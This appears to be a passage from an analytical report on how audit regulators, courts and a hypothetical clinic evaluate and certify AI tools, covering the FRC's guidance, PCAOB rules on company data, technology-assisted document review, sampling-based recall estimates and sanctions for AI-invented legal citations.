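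No firm formally measured whether its tools made audits better. Firms counted how many teams used the popular tools, mostly to manage licences. A firm could therefore know that a tool worked as designed and that its staff liked it, but not whether they found more misstatements with it.

Unlike an aircraft company, an audit firm can certify its own tool for many projects at once, and the regulator examines the results later, when it inspects the firm. This is cheaper and quicker, but a mistake in certification can affect hundreds of audits before anyone outside the firm looks at it.

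### The FRC's guidance on generative AI

When the six firms answered those questions, they were using generative AI only for jobs such as chatbots that help staff. By March 2026 the FRC had published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which also covers "agentic" systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance is aimed at the central teams that build and certify the tools.

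The FRC names three risks. The first is deficient output, which can come from the model or the instructions. For example, a firm might ask a tool to assess each of a company's financial controls separately and forget to ask about weaknesses they share. The tool could then follow its instructions exactly and still make the controls look stronger than they are.

A separate risk is that an auditor misuses accurate output by misreading it. Suppose a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarises those it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the contracts may never look for other obligations in them, such as a promise that will cost the company money next year.

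The remaining risk is that the firm's method violates auditing standards even though the tool and the auditor both do what the firm intended. This can happen when a firm relies too heavily on a tool that examines every transaction but provides little conclusive evidence about any one of them.

Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design, certification, staff education and human review. The FRC lets them rely more on some of these and less on others. If tests go well and staff know how to use the tool, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests give less assurance, so the review should be heavier.

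Certification under this guidance covers a tool for one use case, so a firm that has certified a model to summarise minutes has not certified it to read contracts. The firm usually cannot inspect the model's training data or inner workings, because a vendor owns them. The FRC doesn't think this rules out using the model, but says it may affect how much testing the firm does.

Unlike the aviation standard, the guidance also lets a firm accept a higher risk of deficient output from an AI procedure if the procedure still leaves a lower risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives would. This is sensible, since the old procedures miss things too. But a firm can apply the principle with confidence only if it knows how well both procedures work, and in 2024 none of the six firms was formally measuring how its tools affected audit quality.

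### Reviewing contracts, from design to sign-off

One of the FRC's examples describes a hypothetical firm that builds a tool for auditing revenue. Auditors need to know whether a company has recorded its sales correctly and has not, for instance, counted a payment for next year's work as this year's revenue. They usually read a sample of contracts, choosing those that seem riskier. The firm wants AI to choose the sample.

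The tool first divides each contract into numbered passages. A language model then extracts the terms that may indicate risk. Some indicators, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract, need no interpretation, but the model uses a separate prompt to evaluate each one that needs judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. The tool then adds up the indicators with an ordinary calculation and sends the auditor every contract that scores above a threshold.

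Suppose a refund clause scores 3, a payment that depends on results scores 4, and the tool selects any contract that scores 6 or more for an auditor to read. A contract with both terms scores 7 and is selected. If the model misses the refund clause, the contract scores 4 and no auditor reads it.

Much of the design work is meant to prevent that. Accounting specialists help write the prompts, and auditors have to use them as written. The model must cite the passage behind each extract and is prompted to refer uncertain cases to a human. The language model plays no part in the calculation.

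To certify the tool, the firm tests each prompt separately, using contracts from different sectors that word the same terms differently. It includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model asks for help. The certifiers also work out which combinations of indicators would cross the threshold, and ask the specialists whether those combinations are reasonable. Then they test the whole tool on a broad range of contracts.

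Before using the tool, a team has to check that its audit meets the firm's criteria for the company, its revenue and its contracts. The team considers whether the tool's selection as a whole fits what it knows about the company, but doesn't check the classification of every contract. It also answers any questions the model refers to it. It then tests the selected contracts, looking at the risks the tool found in each. The team records in the audit file that it used an AI tool, why the tool was suitable, which contracts the tool selected and why, and what the team's own tests showed. The auditor considers those results alongside the other work on revenue before signing the opinion.

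To decide how good the selection has to be, the firm starts with how much assurance it needs about revenue, then allows for what its other procedures provide and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. It compares the tool with other ways of choosing a sample of risky contracts, and adjusts the threshold if the model is weaker than it hoped. In the numerical example, lowering the threshold to 4 would add the contract with the overlooked clause to the sample, but auditors would have more contracts to read.

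This reasoning is better than a general instruction to keep a human in the loop, because it starts from what depends on the output. But it is imprecise at almost every step. The FRC sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement. A firm could base that judgement on much stronger evidence by having specialists mark the risky contracts in a sample of several hundred and counting how many of those the tool selects.

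Because the tool picks risky contracts on purpose, a clean result for them cannot be projected onto the contracts nobody reads, as the result from a random sample could be. The FRC asks auditors to stay alert, while testing, for signs that the other contracts are riskier than expected. The PCAOB's amended standards in the United States are stricter. An auditor who picks specific items must determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the others, and must test for it if there is.

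### Different answers, new versions and human review

A language model may answer the same prompt differently when run again, so it could select a contract near the threshold on one run and not on another. The FRC counts unexplained inconsistency with earlier output as a deficiency, along with invented and missing information. A firm can reduce the variation by changing the model's settings, or by running the task several times and having a person or another model choose or combine the results. Repeating the task with one model evens out random differences but won't help if the model always misreads a clause. Using different models offers some protection against such errors.

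The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which deals mainly with documentation, lets a team that runs a tool several times judge whether to record every run or only the last. This is too lenient for a tool whose answers vary, because a team could rerun it until an awkward contract dropped out of the sample, and a reviewer would see only the final selection. Software that saves every run automatically would remove the problem with little extra work.

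Vendors also update their models. The FRC advises firms to control whether and how an update reaches audits. It lists reasons to recertify a tool, including an update that materially alters its performance, a materially different use, observed faults and the passage of time. In practice a firm would need to rerun its test contracts before releasing each update to audit teams, because it can't otherwise tell whether performance has changed.

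A firm that controls a tool's version can fairly easily keep its auditors on the approved one. In one FRC example, a firm builds a model and freezes it before release, and the audit software opens only the latest approved version. Some vendors update a tool continuously and don't number the versions. The firm must then document how it ensures that the tool remains suitable, but the FRC lets it choose the method, and an aircraft company could not keep a tool qualified on those terms.

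The amount of human review differs a good deal between the regulator's examples.

| Tool | What it does | What auditors review |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of board minutes | Points out matters that may affect the audit | All the minutes, with a closer reading of cited passages where the summary is unexpected or affects the risk assessment |
| Contract review | Chooses the contracts to test | The selected contracts, and whether the selection as a whole makes sense |
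| Journal testing | Flags unusual entries in the company's books | Every high-risk entry, and why it was reasonable for the AI to find it unusual |

The firm with the board-minutes tool considered building a more complex system that might have let auditors skip the minutes. It doubted that current models would be consistent enough, and concluded that having someone read the minutes was more efficient. Auditors therefore still read all the minutes, though the tool may point them to something they would have missed. Because auditors read the minutes, the firm could also accept more errors when certifying the tool than it otherwise would have. The FRC reasons that the contract tool's performance in testing is a good guide to its performance in use, because by default no human corrects its individual classifications.

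The FRC generally bases the extent of review on the risk left after other precautions, how well a reviewer could catch the errors, and the damage an uncaught error would do. Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a mistake, and may need to form their own view before looking at the tool's. The FRC's guidance includes no figures on how reliably people catch a model's errors, which would need to be tested by experiment.

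In the FRC's fictional journal example, the auditors of a listed retailer learn from flags that turn out to be harmless. Their tool flags entries whose value is unusual for their description and time of posting. They follow up a group of flagged entries and find the values correct, which makes them suspicious of the similar entries that the tool did not flag. They investigate and find that those entries record genuine transactions but were given the wrong description, so the tool had correctly analysed incorrect data. They discover the error because the firm's method requires them to ask why each flag was reasonable.

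### American rules on the data

American regulators have concentrated on that last problem. The PCAOB's June 2024 amendments concern technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic records. An investor advisory group had warned the regulator that auditors might rely too heavily on information supplied by the audited company.

Suppose a company invents a $50,000 sale and adds a matching $50,000 to its electronic record of payments received from the bank. The auditor's program compares every sale with every payment and correctly reports that they all match. The match doesn't show that the sale was real, because the company controlled both sets of records.

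Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as purchase orders, shipping documents and payment records. The auditor must understand where the information came from and what the company did to it. The auditor must then either test the information to determine whether the company modified it and what effect any changes had, or test the company's controls over it. Another paragraph already covered information that the company produces itself.

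The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) includes a case much like the one above, but without the fraud. A company receives a daily feed of payments from its bank and converts it for its accounting system. Because the company processes the data, the auditor has to test the data, and can compare some of the payments with bank statements already found reliable. This comparison would expose the false $50,000 payment if the auditor selected it. The bank statements provide an independent check because they did not go through the company's conversion.

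The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, it first applies to the audit of its 2026 accounts.

### The profession's objections

Audit firms supported the aim but disliked the wording. Many of them read an early draft as requiring tests of a company's controls in every case, although some smaller companies have no formal controls to test. In the final version, the PCAOB made clear that auditors could test the information directly.

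The dispute continued. In July 2025, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of American public companies, asked for a one-year delay to paragraph .10A alone. CAQ (2025) argued that firms could read the paragraph in a way that would impose large costs for little benefit. It also pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the PCAOB's rules, had encouraged the PCAOB almost a year earlier to publish guidance, and that none had appeared. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, had warned that the standard "could be very expensive".

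The PCAOB kept the effective date but relaxed enforcement. It said in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) that an auditor may not need a separate test if there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has changed the information enough to make it unreliable. The auditor judges this from the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information, and the results of other work. In that case, the PCAOB will not treat the missing test as a violation in its inspections or enforcement.

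The PCAOB staff give the example of a company that has many small expenses and many unrelated vendors, and stores their PDF invoices as it receives them. Checking each invoice with its vendor would cost far more than the information would be worth, so the profession had a fair point about cases like this. In another example, an auditor compares the tax rates a company supplied with those on tax authorities' websites. The comparison is already part of the audit, so it needs no second test.

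The compromise is weak because it depends on the auditor's opinion of the risk before any test. An auditor who trusts a dishonest client is likely to consider the risk of tampering remote, and may skip the test that would have uncovered it. The exemption makes sense for a thousand small invoices from unconnected vendors, but not for a few large payments that support most of a company's revenue.

### What inspectors can hold against an auditor

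Paragraph .10A doesn't deal with AI specifically or with how firms vet their tools. A separate quality-control standard, QC 1000, covers firms' technology and takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The regulator is also setting up a formal way for auditors to consult it on new questions about AI, according to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants. In October the AICPA issued a practice aid on AI for auditors of financial statements. It covers both the audited company's use of AI and the auditor's own, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

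The PCAOB reports that its inspections and other oversight found auditors breaking its standards when they used technology-assisted analysis. Some had not properly evaluated whether the company's data were relevant and reliable, and others had not properly evaluated items that the analysis identified. Either failure can happen even when the software works correctly.

A regulator can therefore penalise an auditor without showing that the tool was faulty. Even where the PCAOB excuses a missing test under paragraph .10A, auditors must exercise due professional care and document their work. The auditor who accepted the altered payment record would need notes made at the time explaining why tampering seemed remote. In the UK, the FRC assesses firms against its auditing and quality standards, not its AI guidance. A firm's certificate for a tool would help show that the firm chose it carefully,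 but the audit team would still have to show that it had enough evidence for its opinion.

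## Document review by machine, and invented citations

Since 2012, courts have let lawyers use software to choose which documents to read, much as the contract tool in the FRC's example does for auditors. In a large lawsuit, each side must search its own records and hand over whatever is relevant, a stage called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. Lawyers may leave much of that search to a program. But when lawyers have relied on a chatbot to find past cases for a brief and it has invented some, courts have fined them, suspended them or reported them to their regulators.

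### Training a program on a lawyer's decisions

Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. MSL put the cost of review at $5 a document, which comes to about $15 million for all of them. It proposed technology-assisted review, in which a program learns from lawyers' decisions on a few thousand documents and then sorts the rest. The plaintiffs accepted the idea but disputed the details. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first judicial opinion approving the method. Andrew Peck, the federal magistrate judge in New York who wrote it, had recommended such software in a magazine article a few months earlier.

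MSL's senior lawyers first read a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one relevant or not. They added emails they had picked themselves, the top fifty results of searches such as "promotion and Da Silva Moore", and 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' search terms. The program identified the features the relevant emails shared and scored every email from 0 to 100. The lawyers would then read at least 500 more documents in each of seven rounds, to see whether the program was still finding new relevant ones. At the end they would read a random sample of 2,399 emails the program had rejected. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it used for this, except confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

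Each side also wanted Peck to set a limit in advance. MSL wanted to stop at the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, which Peck called "a pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails scored lower. The plaintiffs wanted to limit how many relevant emails the final sample could contain. Peck thought this was premature too, because one crucial email among the rejected emails might mean retraining the program, while several that repeated known facts might not matter.

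### Comparisons with human reviewers

Recall and precision measure the quality of a search. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant.

Lawyers had long treated having people read every document as the best way to search. Peck called this a myth and cited three studies. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron gave experienced legal searchers 40,000 documents about a train accident in the San Francisco area. Using keywords and other techniques, the searchers believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 percent. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat and two colleagues compared two computer systems with a new team of human reviewers, and found that the systems agreed with an earlier human review at least as closely as the new team did. Maura Grossman, a litigator,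 and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, used data from a research competition in document search to show that technology-assisted review required people to read, on average, only 1.9 percent of the documents.

An Irish judge later cited average figures from the competition's 2009 round. Manual review averaged 59.3 percent recall and 31.7 percent precision, compared with 76.7 and 84.7 percent for technology-assisted review. So about two in three documents the human reviewers picked were irrelevant.

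These studies have limits. Roitblat judged correctness against a human review, and he reported that reviewers agree only about 70 to 75 percent of the time. Grossman and Cormack warned that technology-assisted reviews are not all equally good. The studies show that a well-run machine review can beat a typical human one, but a lawyer still has to check whether her own review went well.

### How the method became routine

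In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) wrote that it was by then "black letter law" that courts would permit technology-assisted review if the party searching its own documents wanted it. He noted that courts had refused to force the method on an unwilling party. He also insisted that courts should not hold it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because lawyers would then spend the savings from using it on arguments about the software.

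An English court approved the use of such software a year later, in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016). The case involved 3.1 million documents after duplicates were removed. A manual search would have cost several million pounds, while estimates for the software ran from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees. The dispute was worth tens of millions. Master Matthews gave ten reasons for approval, including the lack of any evidence that the software was less accurate than people. He also thought it more consistent to apply one senior lawyer's judgement to every document than to use dozens or even hundreds of junior reviewers.

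The parties in all three cases had agreed to use the software, which made approval easier. But the Irish High Court approved its use over an objection in 2015, and an English court did the same in *BCA Trading* in May 2016, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of Predictive Coding in the UK Continues to Grow*.

Judges disagreed over whether the other side could see the documents that trained the program. One New York judge ordered full access, and an Indiana judge found no authority to do so. Supporters of access argue that the program repeats its trainers' mistakes across the whole collection. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, the parties told the judge in 2015 that lawyers had marked some relevant training documents as irrelevant. Opponents of access argue that a lawyer's choice of examples reveals her strategy. Grossman and Cormack added that seeing the examples gives the other side "false comfort".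 Many newer programs also keep learning as lawyers read each batch, so the first examples matter much less. Peck suggested that a party who doubted the search could instead look at an estimate of recall at the end.

### Estimating what the program missed

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and the program selects 100,000. Lawyers read all of those and find that 80,000 are relevant, so precision is 80 percent. To calculate recall, they also need to know how many of the 900,000 rejected documents are relevant. They draw a random sample of 1,500 rejects and find that 15, or 1 percent, are relevant, which suggests that about 9,000 of all the rejects are.

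| | Program selected | Program rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 80,000 | about 9,000 | about 89,000 |
| Not relevant | 20,000 | about 891,000 | about 911,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is therefore about 80,000 / 89,000, or 90 percent.

The estimate depends partly on chance, because another random sample of 1,500 documents might easily include 11 relevant ones or 19. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this by using a method that, over many repeated samples, would produce a range containing the true figure at least 95 times in 100.

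The lawyers find the upper end of the range by asking how many relevant documents the rejects could contain before a sample with only 15 would be surprising. If 1.64 percent of the rejects were relevant, a sample would contain about 25 on average, and only one sample in 40 would have 15 or fewer. The lower end is 0.56 percent. At that rate a sample would contain about 8 on average, and only one in 40 would have 15 or more. The program has therefore missed between about 5,000 and 14,800 relevant documents. Recall is between 80,000 / 94,800 and 80,000 / 85,000, or roughly 84 to 94 percent.

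Lawyers who want a narrower range have to read more. Halving its width takes about four times the sample, or 6,000 documents. The size of the collection hardly matters. The *Rio Tinto* parties agreed on this formula for the sample size n:

n = X²NP(1 − P) / [ME²(N − 1) + X²P(1 − P)]

N is the number of documents, P is the expected share that is relevant, ME is the margin of error, and X is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With P at 0.5, the most cautious choice, and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 2,395 for one million documents and 2,399, the figure in *Da Silva Moore*, for three million.

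Recall can be low even when only a small share of the rejects is relevant. Suppose the program had found only 8,000 relevant documents and missed 9,000, which made up 1 percent of the rejects. The lawyers could truthfully report that 99 percent of the rejects were irrelevant, but recall would be 8,000 / 17,000, or 47 percent.

The interval is also valid only if the reviewer classifies every document in the sample correctly. If she misses a third of the relevant documents, the sample contained about 22 relevant documents, and recall is closer to 86 percent.

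This procedure gives good evidence that the program sorted these million documents well, but almost none about how well it will sort another company's emails in a different dispute. Matthews pointed out that lawyers have to train the software afresh for every case, so each use is "bespoke". They must also sample the rejected documents each time. Because they test the output they are about to rely on, they do not have to argue that the test conditions resembled the real ones, as an aircraft company must when it tests a tool before relying on it.

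### Language models as reviewers

Lawyers now also use language models for this work. They write instructions that describe what is relevant, instead of training a program on examples, and the model decides on each document and gives a reason. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which a federal court in California decided on 30 June 2026, LinkedIn narrowed its documents with search terms, then used a product called Relativity aiR to filter out the irrelevant ones. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model made the final decisions and people checked samples from each category.

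The plaintiffs did not contest that use of the model, but they wanted LinkedIn's validation results, including its estimate of the relevant documents among the rejects, the error rate, and figures on its reviewers. As Epiq's *AI and the Law* reports, the judge refused to order LinkedIn to provide them. The parties' protocol required them to disclose that they were using technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. The judge treated the language model as another form of technology-assisted review, so the usual rule applied. As Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains, a party must show a specific deficiency in what it received before it can investigate how the other side searched.

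ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* objects that language models differ from the older method, which trains a classifier on documents that people have marked. The difference matters less at the end of a review, because the recall calculation uses only the selected and rejected piles and works the same way whether a language model, an older classifier or a team of law students sorted them. It matters more at the start, where instructions replace the training examples and a badly worded instruction can exclude a whole kind of document. If lawyers rewrite the instructions after checking a sample, they need a fresh sample for the final estimate, because they used the first one to revise the instructions.

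The result in *Schulte* is hard to reconcile with *Rio Tinto*, where Peck argued that the other side could do without the training documents because it could look at the recall estimate. LinkedIn's opponents got neither. They would also have trouble showing a specific deficiency, because they could not see the documents the model had rejected. The judge in *Schulte* did at least treat software and human reviewers alike, since courts don't usually ask for the error rates of human reviewers.

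Search terms applied before the model's review can exclude relevant documents. If they keep 70 percent of the relevant documents and the model finds 90 percent of those, overall recall is 63 percent. A sample of the model's rejects would not reveal the documents the search terms excluded, so lawyers need to sample those as well.

Other parties have agreed to disclose more. In *James v. Cerebras*, the two sides adopted a protocol for generative AI with disclosure rules and validation calculations. A party that lets a model decide what to hand over must also disclose the instructions it gave the model. Kelly Twigger, who discusses discovery rulings on a podcast, said that when she read the protocol, she thought she would never agree to any of it.

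### Citations to cases that do not exist

When a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, it may invent a case name, a court and a quotation that look real. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

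Castel found bad faith in the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance" and their false and misleading statements to the court, and did not punish them merely for using ChatGPT, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Later judges have also considered what lawyers did after someone noticed the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the federal court in Oregon called it a coverup when a lawyer deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they were meant to support.

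In the leading English decision, *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), a barrister for a homeless man cited five nonexistent cases in his claim against a London council. She denied using AI in the way the court suspected. The High Court warned that lawyers who research with AI have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It referred the barrister to her regulator but decided not to start contempt proceedings.

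The American Bar Association had already issued guidance in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which says the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is close to the reasoning behind sampling in document review, but it doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking her citations. The association also expects law firms' managers to set clear policies on the use of AI.

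### Research products sold to lawyers

A lawyer might expect more sympathy for relying on a research product from an established legal publisher. These products search a library of real cases and give the results to a language model, which makes invention less common but does not end it. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading products gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Publishers have updated their products since, so current rates may be lower.

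In *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal to the Sixth Circuit against a prison sentence, a court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool on the research service Westlaw, to produce a first draft of his brief. He then spent six hours working on it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The cases cited were all real, but the brief contained three fake quotations and misdescribed two of the decisions. It claimed that one court had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld it.

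The lawyer told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program. The judges answered that lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can go wrong, even if a trusted legal technology provider sponsors it. They also said that lawyers must check every citation. He lost the case and his fee, and the court sent its opinion to disciplinary officials.

Other courts have been no more lenient. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists three American decisions from two days in April 2026 in which lawyers had used CoCounsel or a LexisNexis product. Each lawyer had to pay between $1,001 and $2,500. No court appears to have accepted reliance on such a product as a substitute for reading the case yet.

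### Penalties by late 2026

By December 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had counted 712 decisions worldwide involving AI hallucinations in legal filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 he had counted 2,334, but new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. In Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Charlotin attributed the slowdown mostly to better AI models. He also thought there were not that many cases, all things considered.

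People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries. Of the 1,492 that Vaquill AI counted in October 2026, 587 involved lawyers, and 361 of those were from 2026, up from 207 in 2025. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and ordered payments in 158. The median payment was $3,000, though some penalties were much heavier.

| Case | Consequence |
|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204 in penalties and fees |
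| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |
| *Payne v. State* (Georgia, 2026) | Prosecutor suspended from the state's supreme court for six months; trial court's order cancelled |
| *Ibach v. Stewart* (Alabama, 2026) | $17,200, a ban on filings and a referral to the bar |

Britain has fewer recorded cases. The barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, a $21 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling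 that an AI had invented.

None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. *Farris* also suggests that fewer invented cases may not mean fewer errors, since a false quotation from a real case is harder to spot.

### A missed document and an invented case

Courts could defend treating reliance on software for document review differently from reliance on it for citations, even if the same language model did both. A lawyer who hands over documents promises a reasonable search. Peck wrote that with three million emails no lawyer could honestly certify that the result was complete, whatever method she used. When a lawyer cites a case, however, she asserts that it exists and supports her point, and she can look it up in minutes.

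Sampling therefore makes sense for document review but not for citations. If a research tool gets 99 percent of its citations right, a brief with 20 of them still has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, since 0.99 to the twentieth power is 0.82. Accuracy of 99 percent would be excellent in document review, but a lawyer has no reason to accept it in a brief when she can check all 20 citations in an afternoon.

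Courts may also tolerate machine review partly because people rarely see its mistakes. The other side can discover an invented case by looking it up, but it can't look for an email it never received. Judges could easily test this by making each party disclose the size of its final sample, the number of relevant documents it found, and the resulting recall estimate. The same rule should apply to parties that use human reviewers.

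## Testing a general-purpose model for one professional task

Lawyers can sample the documents their software rejected because the whole collection exists before they rely on the result. Suppose a hospital clinic receives 50,000 referral letters a year, and staff copy each patient's allergies and current medicines into the clinic's records. The clinic wants a general-purpose model to do the copying, with nobody rereading the letters. It has to decide whether to rely on the model before doctors have written the letters.

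Swedish radiologists faced a similar decision about Transpara, but researchers had tested one version of it for one job on about 100,000 women. Nobody has run such a trial of the clinic's model on referral letters. The clinic can run its own test, but several features of general-purpose models make a test harder to design and cause its results to go out of date sooner.

### Published rules for a model's behaviour

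Nobody has specified what a general-purpose model must output for each request. Developers do publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These cover, for example, whose instructions a model should follow, which requests it should refuse and how it should handle uncertainty. A tester could use them to show that a model had wrongly ignored a user's instruction.

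General rules in favour of honesty and care don't define correct output for a particular job. Suppose a letter says that penicillin gave a patient a rash in childhood, but that she has since taken amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, without trouble. A model could follow those rules and list a penicillin allergy, leave it out, or list it with a note.

The clinic can write a usable specification for this one task, even though the developer can't write one for the whole model. It might require the model to list every allergy the letter mentions, along with anything in the letter that casts doubt on one of them. With a few pages of such rules, two pharmacists could agree on whether the model had made an error for nearly every letter. The clinic still can't verify the model by inspecting it, for the same reason that an aircraft company can't qualify a model as a code generator, so it has to depend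 on tests of the output.

### Similar requests with different results

Unlike a conventional program, a language model may handle one letter correctly and fail on a near copy.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 136 families of four easy questions, with tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph or following a simple rule for rearranging text. The questions in a family differed only in details like names, layout or the order of clauses. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions four times.

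| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

When one of the twelve best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one. In 61 to 85 percent of such families, the model got the other three right every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although reviewers had confirmed that its logic matched the rest. A clinic that tests a model on one letter of each kind would therefore learn little. It needs to test a large number of letters, chosen at random.

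The figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they tried had gotten wrong during the writing process. People were right only 91 percent of the time on the original questions, even after the researchers had dropped the ones people found hard. Most of the models' mistakes were in reading images. The nine best models were right on all 16 tries for 83 to 97 percent of text-only question families, but for only 64 to 89 percent of those with images. This could matter for letters that arrive as scans.

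Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The second kind of failure is easier for the clinic to measure, though it may alarm engineers who are used to programs that give the same output for the same input. If the clinic runs each test letter once, and later runs each real letter once, random failures will occur in the test about as often as in use. This stops being true if staff reword the request or rerun a letter whenever they dislike the answer.

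Settings matter as much as wording. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon could reason before answering, its score on all 16 tries fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent for arithmetic and rule-following questions, but by only about 3 points for questions about pictures. A manager who lowers that setting to save money changes the tool, even though its name and version stay the same.

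### Guesses about missing facts

Some letters will be smudged or will name a medicine without the dose. The model should then report that the information is missing, but models vary widely in how often they guess instead. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, uses it to calculate a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct.

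The name is easy to misread because the rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, and admits ignorance or answers only in part on about 16. A rate of 4 percent means one or two wrong answers. Current models have both rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the firm's page on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

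The questions test memory, whereas the clinic's model has the letter to work from, so it would probably guess less. But the clinic can't infer much about guessing from a model's general reputation, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the firm's overall index. The clinic should include unclear letters in its test.

A vendor's own figure is a weak substitute for testing the model on the task itself. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company lowered the hallucination rate on its announcement page from 4.2 to 2 percent within about three hours. It also lowered the figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance users would get. Even if the later figures were more accurate,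 a clinic could not tell from them how often the model guesses about doses.

### New versions under an old name

Kelly and colleagues tried their draft questions on several models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired that model and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A clinic whose software was set to use the older model would have received answers from the newer one without changing anything.

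Model versions are also replaced quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page already lists the earlier model as deprecated. A newer version can be better overall but worse at one task. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' general index but scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. That kind of decline would matter more to a clinic than to most users, since leaving out an allergy could be its model's most dangerous error.

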